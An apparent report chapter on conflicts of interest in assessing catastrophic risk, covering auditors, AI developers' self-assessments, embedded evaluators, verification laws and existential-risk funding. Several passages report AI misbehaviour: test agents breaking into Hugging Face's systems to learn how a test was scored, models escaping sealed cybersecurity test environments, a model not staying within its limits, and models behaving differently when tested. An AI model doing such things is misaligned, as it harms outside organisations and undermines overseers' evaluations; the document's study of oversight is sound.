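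Laboratory experiments give mixed results on whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps, and outside the laboratory an adviser may have a reputation to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations at stake. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that some other experiments found benefits, but object that disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but it is rarely so obvious when an assessor of a catastrophic risk is lying.

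Disclosure reveals the likely direction of a bias but not its size. A reader who knew of Fouchier's funding and patent could guess that his estimate might be too low, but couldn't tell whether to multiply it by two or by a million. Disclosure is more useful when it prompts somebody to commission a second assessment.

### Auditors who believe their own conclusions

Professional auditors may be biased without knowing it, unlike the advisers with the coin jars, who had an obvious incentive to mislead. After a series of American accounting scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. For example, an accountant might give a valued client the benefit of the doubt on one unclear entry, then treat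 that decision as the normal standard the following year.

Large accounting firms had also been selling consulting services to the companies they audited. These services sometimes brought in up to 70% of a firm's revenue, according to *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The testimony criticised regulators for treating the problem as deliberate corruption that moral appeals or threats of punishment could solve, and for overlooking unconscious bias.

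An experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) supports this explanation. People's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, so they apparently believed what they said.

A scholar named Nelson thought this kind of evidence didn't yet justify reform, and argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's. Nelson's caution has some basis, because an experiment can show that such a bias exists without showing how often it distorts real audits.

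The Gujarat trial is weaker evidence about unintentional bias, because auditors who report readings they never took know that their reports are false. Random assignment might still reduce this bias by preventing the long relationships in which auditors come to share a client's view.

### Ways to separate the payer from the assessor

American companies listed on the stock market must pay a yearly fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline their auditors. The fee is compulsory and the SEC approves the board's budget, so no company can punish the board by refusing to pay. But the fee covers only the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the SEC had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so.

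The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. The sponsors' interests also partly offset each other, since manufacturers usually gain from findings of low harm and a regulator may need evidence of harm to justify its rules. But either sponsor could still cut its contribution if it disliked the results.

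Kalkar and colleagues review these and other arrangements as possible models for paying AI auditors, which several US states have begun to regulate.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees to the regulator | The regulator depends on the industry for part of its budget |
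| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts | Meta, through a trust it cannot revoke | The trust needs further money from Meta |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands can refuse to join |

They recommend a compulsory pool in which one body decides which auditors are qualified and a separately governed administrator assigns and pays them. This is the closest of these arrangements to the Gujarat system. Those recommending it also have an interest, since some work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation of AI and could benefit from the money.

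A pool also shifts power to whoever runs it. A government-run pool is an improvement when companies create the risk and the government is reasonably impartial. It would do little to make assessments of the US nuclear arsenal, or of the reactors that the Department of Energy promotes, more independent, because the government would be running the fund that pays for checks on itself.

### Risks that nobody can measure twice

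The trial worked because a second team could return to the same chimney and measure again. If an agency puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, nobody can check that figure by measurement. Another team can repeat the calculation, but it will often have to use the same scarce data and guess at the same missing numbers, as Fouchier and his critics did.

An accuracy bonus would therefore be hard to copy. An administrator could pay assessors when their estimates are close to a second expert's, but this would reward agreement rather than accuracy. If both experts had trained in the same field and left out the same danger, both would still collect the bonus.

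Random assignment would be easier to copy, but it needs enough assessors to choose from. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and most of their task was standard laboratory work. Choosing randomly among the few physicists who understood strangelets would not have removed their interest in the collider's results.

Outsiders can recheck many of the facts behind an estimate of a small probability. They can test whether a reactor's backup generators start, compare a laboratory's accident log with what its staff remember, or compare a computer model's results with a past experiment. American nuclear regulators already ask for such comparisons between models and experiments. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to say when they have no validated method for answering a question. A pooled fund could pay for repeat checks of the measurable parts and require assessors to mark the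 remaining figures as judgement. The firms being assessed would no longer choose who made those judgements.

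## AI developers assessing their own models

Developers of advanced AI choose their outside assessors, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and make most of the important judgements themselves. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems, called frontier models. Each company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them and publishes its own account of the results.

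### From the safety framework to the published report

A self-assessment starts with a safety framework, where the developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets several thresholds. A model would cross one of them if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

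Another threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This definition is unusually precise, but outsiders can't apply it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about the company's computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Applying the definition also requires judging how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from hiring more people.

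A developer that assesses its own model chooses the tests and runs them. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because the technology is developing too fast. That reason is fair, but it leaves the company free to choose tests after seeing how the model performs. Tests can also miss a danger because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo, which checks models for deceptive behaviour, was hoping to do this earlier testing itself.

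After the tests, the developer judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It usually explains its decision in a system card, a report that it publishes with the model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because significant help is less than replacing a specialist. However, Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it.

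Deciding whether to release a model requires judging how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) makes this a separate step, called "systemic risk acceptance determination". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its internal Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. A government can sometimes intervene. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

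Finally, the developer publishes its findings. Anthropic now issues Risk Reports in which it states whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, and it removes details it considers sensitive. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments few and vague, so that they are harder to violate.

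### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

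Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 3% (1 − 0.99³). If one paused, this would fall to about 2%. In this example, Anthropic's argument works only if losing the careful developer's research and influence would add more than about one percentage point to the risk from the other two.

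That could be true, but nobody has measured it, and Anthropic was estimating the effect of a pause that would have cost it money. The company gave up the pledge before the pledge had harmed it, and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still credited the company for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its commitments later.

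Anthropic replaced the pledge with two weaker kinds of commitment. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, and it promises to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If several companies would each stop if the others did, they still need a way to verify that everyone has stopped. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

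According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together under terms everyone can verify.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit versions of this idea at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their review came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

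In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer and to acknowledge the change publicly. The reasoning is that guarding a second dangerous model achieves little if attackers can already use the first.

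To apply the clause, however, OpenAI has to know how capable a rival's model is and how strong its safeguards are. Developers find both hard to establish even for their own models. A rival may exaggerate what its model can do or keep some safeguards secret, and either would make it easier for OpenAI to justify lowering its own safeguards.

The reasoning also fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a model with weak safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. If it has 10 million users, 10 people receive such advice. If a competitor with 200 million users then weakens its safeguards to the same level, another 200 people receive it.

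Small concessions can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the permitted risk doubles after about fifteen rounds (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1), although no single step looks alarming. European transport regulation instead requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so standards can't fall. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax a safety measure by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

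### How outsiders grade the developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The companies scored worst on some basic requirements. None scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, so an outsider could never show that they had broken the promise.

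The scores reflect written promises, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework requires. The graders also had to use their own judgement. Reactor operators had decades to develop the practices in the scoring scheme, and AI companies have not. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

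The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which covered their conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The graders also have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Stelling's team worked at SaferAI, which promotes the kind of risk management it was scoring. The two groups used different methods and both ranked Anthropic first, which is some evidence that their scores reflect real differences between companies. However, both methods would tend to favour a company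 that writes detailed safety documents.

### When developers report bad news about themselves

Developers sometimes announce that their own models are dangerous, so commercial interest does not decide every assessment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the unreleased model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI formally placed GPT-6 Astra at that level, the first of its models to reach it, and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

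Both decisions restricted products that OpenAI could have sold, but by then the company was under heavy outside pressure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. The two decisions therefore don't show what OpenAI would have done without that pressure.

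On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting break-ins that might otherwise have stayed private, but both developers had wrongly believed that their test environments were secure, which they were well placed to check. Events exposed this error, whereas most judgements about catastrophe cannot be tested that way.

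After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI allowed a small outside investigation by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total. The magazine has an interest of its own, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

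METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This gave the public an assessment of the agents' motives from outside the company that had trained them. The investigators acknowledged that they could check little of the material themselves. There was so much of it that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt added that there were no good methods yet for overseeing many AI agents working together.

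In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, not a court's finding. If it is correct, the incidents the public had heard most about were a small share of the total.

### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

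Some critics suspect that developers exaggerate the danger of their models rather than understate it, because a model that might threaten the world sounds impressive or because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors.

In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would concentrate control of AI in a few companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. These critics had interests too. Ng invested in AI start-ups, Meta gave its models away and might have been hurt by licensing rules, and Sacks was a venture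 capitalist in an administration that opposed strict regulation.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But an exaggerated warning can be sincere, as the one at Asilomar was.

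Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His warning is hard to explain as corporate strategy, because he no longer worked for a company that could profit from it. Anthropic recommends in its current policy that regulators spare small competitors unnecessary burdens. However, Anthropic gives up little by recommending this, and it could still gain from regulation in other ways.

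Kalkar and colleagues argue that, even if no one has invented a danger, a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda for outside evaluation and draws attention away from more common harms. As an example, they cite a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A company might well draft such a narrow bill to avoid responsibility for smaller harms, though it would probably have asked for a broader law if it wanted to burden its rivals with regulation.

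The two suspicions are compatible because they concern different claims. A developer gains if customers believe that its model is extremely powerful and that its safeguards make it safe to use, so it has an interest in a high estimate of what the model could do and a low estimate of the risk that remains after release. Classifying Astra as Critical could advertise its abilities, but shelving its successor could not bring in any sales. The claim that a released model's safeguards are adequate most needs an outside check, because sales depend on it directly.

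### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies and several others pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and lets each company choose its own auditors or evaluators.

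The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The fear is understandable, but details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Anthropic said that the investigation did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it only removed confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports.

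On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work under much better terms than Reuters had described. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations.

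| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with six staff and access close to that of the company's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
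| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, with six staff over four months | OpenAI selects the employees it can interview and may withhold or redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions | Works within access and resources agreed with OpenAI |
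| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Under one of Apollo's conditions, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can therefore keep some of what employees say from the public, although Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

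Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Whoever is right, an evaluator who depends on interviews learns less if staff fear for their jobs.

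Payment is another problem. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

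Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. If the developer declines to renew an agreement, the evaluator loses work that it can't do anywhere else. There are also so few evaluators that they know the people they assess. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo had done several joint studies with OpenAI before it began assessing the company. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers often belong to the same social circles and share ideas about which dangers matter. Such evaluators might overlook the same risks as the developers even if no one pressures them. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's agreements address some of these conflicts with rules on disclosing interests and on waiting periods.

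*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. It places the best practice at the time at only the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve that. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. These contributors also know from experience how much influence developers have over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

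### Laws on independent verification

Under voluntary arrangements, a developer that dislikes its evaluators can find others or stop inviting them. Several American laws and bills would limit that freedom. Some rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

| Law or bill | Whom it requires to undergo assessment | Who approves the assessors |
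|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named authority, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The US Department of Commerce, through licences |

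Illinois's law makes audits compulsory but names no authority to approve the auditors, so developers will probably choose their own. California will have a list of approved organisations, but a developer can ignore it. The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory assessment with federal licensing, though a developer might still be able to choose a lenient organisation from among those licensed.

The question of who should pay auditors remains open. The Illinois law might count an auditor with no shares in a developer as financially independent even though the developer pays its fees. A stricter reading would rule out those fees, so auditors would need another source of money, such as the compulsory pool that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Licensing doesn't guarantee publication, because an auditor with a government licence could still have signed a contract that lets the developer remove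 the auditor's most important evidence.

The federal bill would also give the licensing power to a department whose job includes promoting American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, but under the bill the licensed organisations would carry out the assessments, rather than the department. The seriousness of the conflict would depend largely on whether the department could punish an assessor for an unwelcome result by withdrawing its licence.

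Kalkar and colleagues propose several protections against this kind of pressure. Assessors would record their methods before testing begins and publish the results and limits of every assessment. A neutral authority would settle disputes over access. An assessor could also formally conclude that it had too little evidence to reach a verdict, so a developer that withheld information would risk a published finding that nobody could verify its claims.

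## Existential-risk researchers and the people who fund them

Some of the outside evaluators that AI companies now give access to, such as METR and Redwood Research, have roots in a small research community that studies how humanity might destroy itself. Its members assess catastrophic risks for a living, and most have no reactor, virus or AI model of their own to defend. But much of the money for their salaries comes from a few donors who made their fortunes in technology, some of whom have also owned shares in AI companies.

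### Who pays for the research

At the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released the first version of *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field that listed its main donors. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin was backing a $25 million AI safety programme there. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, had co-founded the centre where Kemp worked. The largest donor listed was Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

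Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The 2021 figures below come from Cremer and Kemp, and the later ones from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | All grants to December 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | $196 million | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | $99 million | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

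The AI figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 total includes grants unrelated to existential risk and the later ones cover only technical safety, security and training people for the field, but the growth is still very large. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. That is almost as much as its entire AI safety budget two years earlier.

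### How donors' interests could shape the research

Cremer and Kemp worry that one set of ideas has come to dominate the field and that it suits the field's funders, though they do not claim that donors dictate results. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that there is value in people becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should take priority. Few people hold all three, but the combination resembles ideas popular in Silicon Valley.

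These beliefs can affect which remedies researchers consider. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers helped found the field, defined existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By this definition, a society that lived in peace and equality for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Giving up technological progress therefore can't be a way to avoid one.

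Many in the field also think dangerous technologies are nearly impossible to stop, because states and companies compete to build them. They recommend developing protective technologies first, such as AI that reliably shares human values. Cremer and Kemp reply that states have shown restraint before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curbed further research.

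A donor who grew rich from software may prefer advice to build a technology carefully over advice not to build it. But donors also look for researchers who already agree with them, so shared views don't show that the money shaped the researchers' ideas. Cremer and Kemp observe that the field is much more willing to stop dangerous experiments on pathogens than to stop AI development. They suspect AI gets gentler treatment because it is central to the techno-utopian vision. It may also be harder to ban a technology that many companies already sell than to ban a small number of virology experiments.

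The complaint that the field seldom asks how to stop dangerous technologies is also less accurate than it was in 2021. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, now campaigns for an international halt. People disagree about whether Coefficient, the largest donor, will fund such campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is weak evidence of Coefficient's motives, since her group did not get a grant. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient.

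### Citizens' assemblies and other remedies

Cremer and Kemp want researchers with more varied backgrounds and values. They also want the field to separate how likely extinction is from which futures are worth having. Policy recommendations would go to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study and discuss a subject, and would need approval from a wider public. Their main reason is that the public would bear the risk. They also cite mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a less diverse group whose members are individually better.

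In an online post, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends and mentors over the paper. By her account, some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared that criticism of leading figures would cost the field its funding. She did not know whether the fear was justified. She went further than the paper and called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and paying for critical work.

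Funders replied in the same discussion. Will MacAskill offered to help pay for serious criticism. He is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and from which many of the field's researchers and donors come. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that anyone who had predicted retaliation did not speak for the organisation. These assurances may be sincere and still not solve the whole problem, because a researcher who expects to lose a grant will keep quiet whatever the funder would have done.

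Others attacked the paper itself, including one reader who called it poorly argued because it jumped between too many subjects and ignored the case for developing protective technologies first. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, not to settle them. Defenders of the field can also say that who pays a researcher doesn't refute the researcher's argument, and that if an estimate of the danger from AI is wrong, somebody still has to find the mistake in it. That is correct about any one paper, but it doesn't address the papers that nobody wrote because nobody would have paid for them.

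The ordinary people in a citizens' assembly can judge how much risk they are willing to accept and what they would give up to reduce it, and experts have no special authority on either question. An assembly is much less useful for working out whether a mirror bacterium could evade the immune system. Cremer and Kemp mostly propose assemblies for policy, and they denied wanting to replace experts. Some critics objected that an assembly would probably cut spending on unfamiliar dangers, when the field's purpose was to study what most people neglected. A supporter answered that researchers confident in their arguments ought to be able to convince a random group of people.

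Having more funders might be easier to arrange. One commenter pointed out that if there were many funders who did not defer to one another, repeated rejection would be stronger evidence that a researcher's work was poor. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. If dozens of donors follow the same few advisers, the extra money will add little independent judgement to the field.

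### The incentive to exaggerate

Researchers in the field also have an incentive to overstate risks. Donors who want to prevent a catastrophe give more when it seems likely, and journalists are more interested in a 10% chance of extinction than in a 0.001% chance. A researcher who proved that AI was harmless might have to find another job, even though the finding would be of great value to the world.

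People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it than people who think the danger is tiny. A survey of specialists would therefore give a higher estimate of the risk than a survey of equally knowledgeable people outside the field, even if every specialist answered honestly.

Some incentives also discourage exaggerating the risk. Many AI safety researchers could earn far more at a company building the technology. Coefficient also funds global health and animal welfare, so it has a reason to notice if it is spending too much on a danger that isn't real, though the staff of its AI programme have less reason to.

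Like the developers, the field can have an interest in both high estimates of the danger and optimism about the safety work that might reduce it.

### How Toby Ord reached 1 in 6

The best-known estimate comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Cremer. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 6.

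| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |

If these causes are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, or a little more than 1 in 6. Without AI, the total would be about 9%.

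Some evidence supports the figure for natural causes. Humans have survived for around 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1-in-100 chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 2 in a billion (0.99^2000), so the true risk must be much lower.

No such record exists for AI, which accounts for most of the total. Ord started from what he took to be the overall expert view, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. He then argued that nobody should be shocked if such systems inherited our future, especially since making them share human values looked difficult. His 1 in 10 estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement.

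Cremer and Kemp object that the AI estimate relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful way to find out whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Answers to that 2016 survey depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, but estimated that it would take about 120 years to automate every job, although the two events are nearly the same.

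Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Tripling the AI figure alone would raise the total to about 36%, and dividing it by three would lower the total to about 12%. His figures already accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks, and he suggested that without a stronger response the risk would be closer to 1 in 3.

These warnings reached fewer people than the number did. Cremer and Kemp complain that newspapers repeatedly reported 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction, although Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. They also argue that a number looks scientific to lay readers even when nobody can check it.

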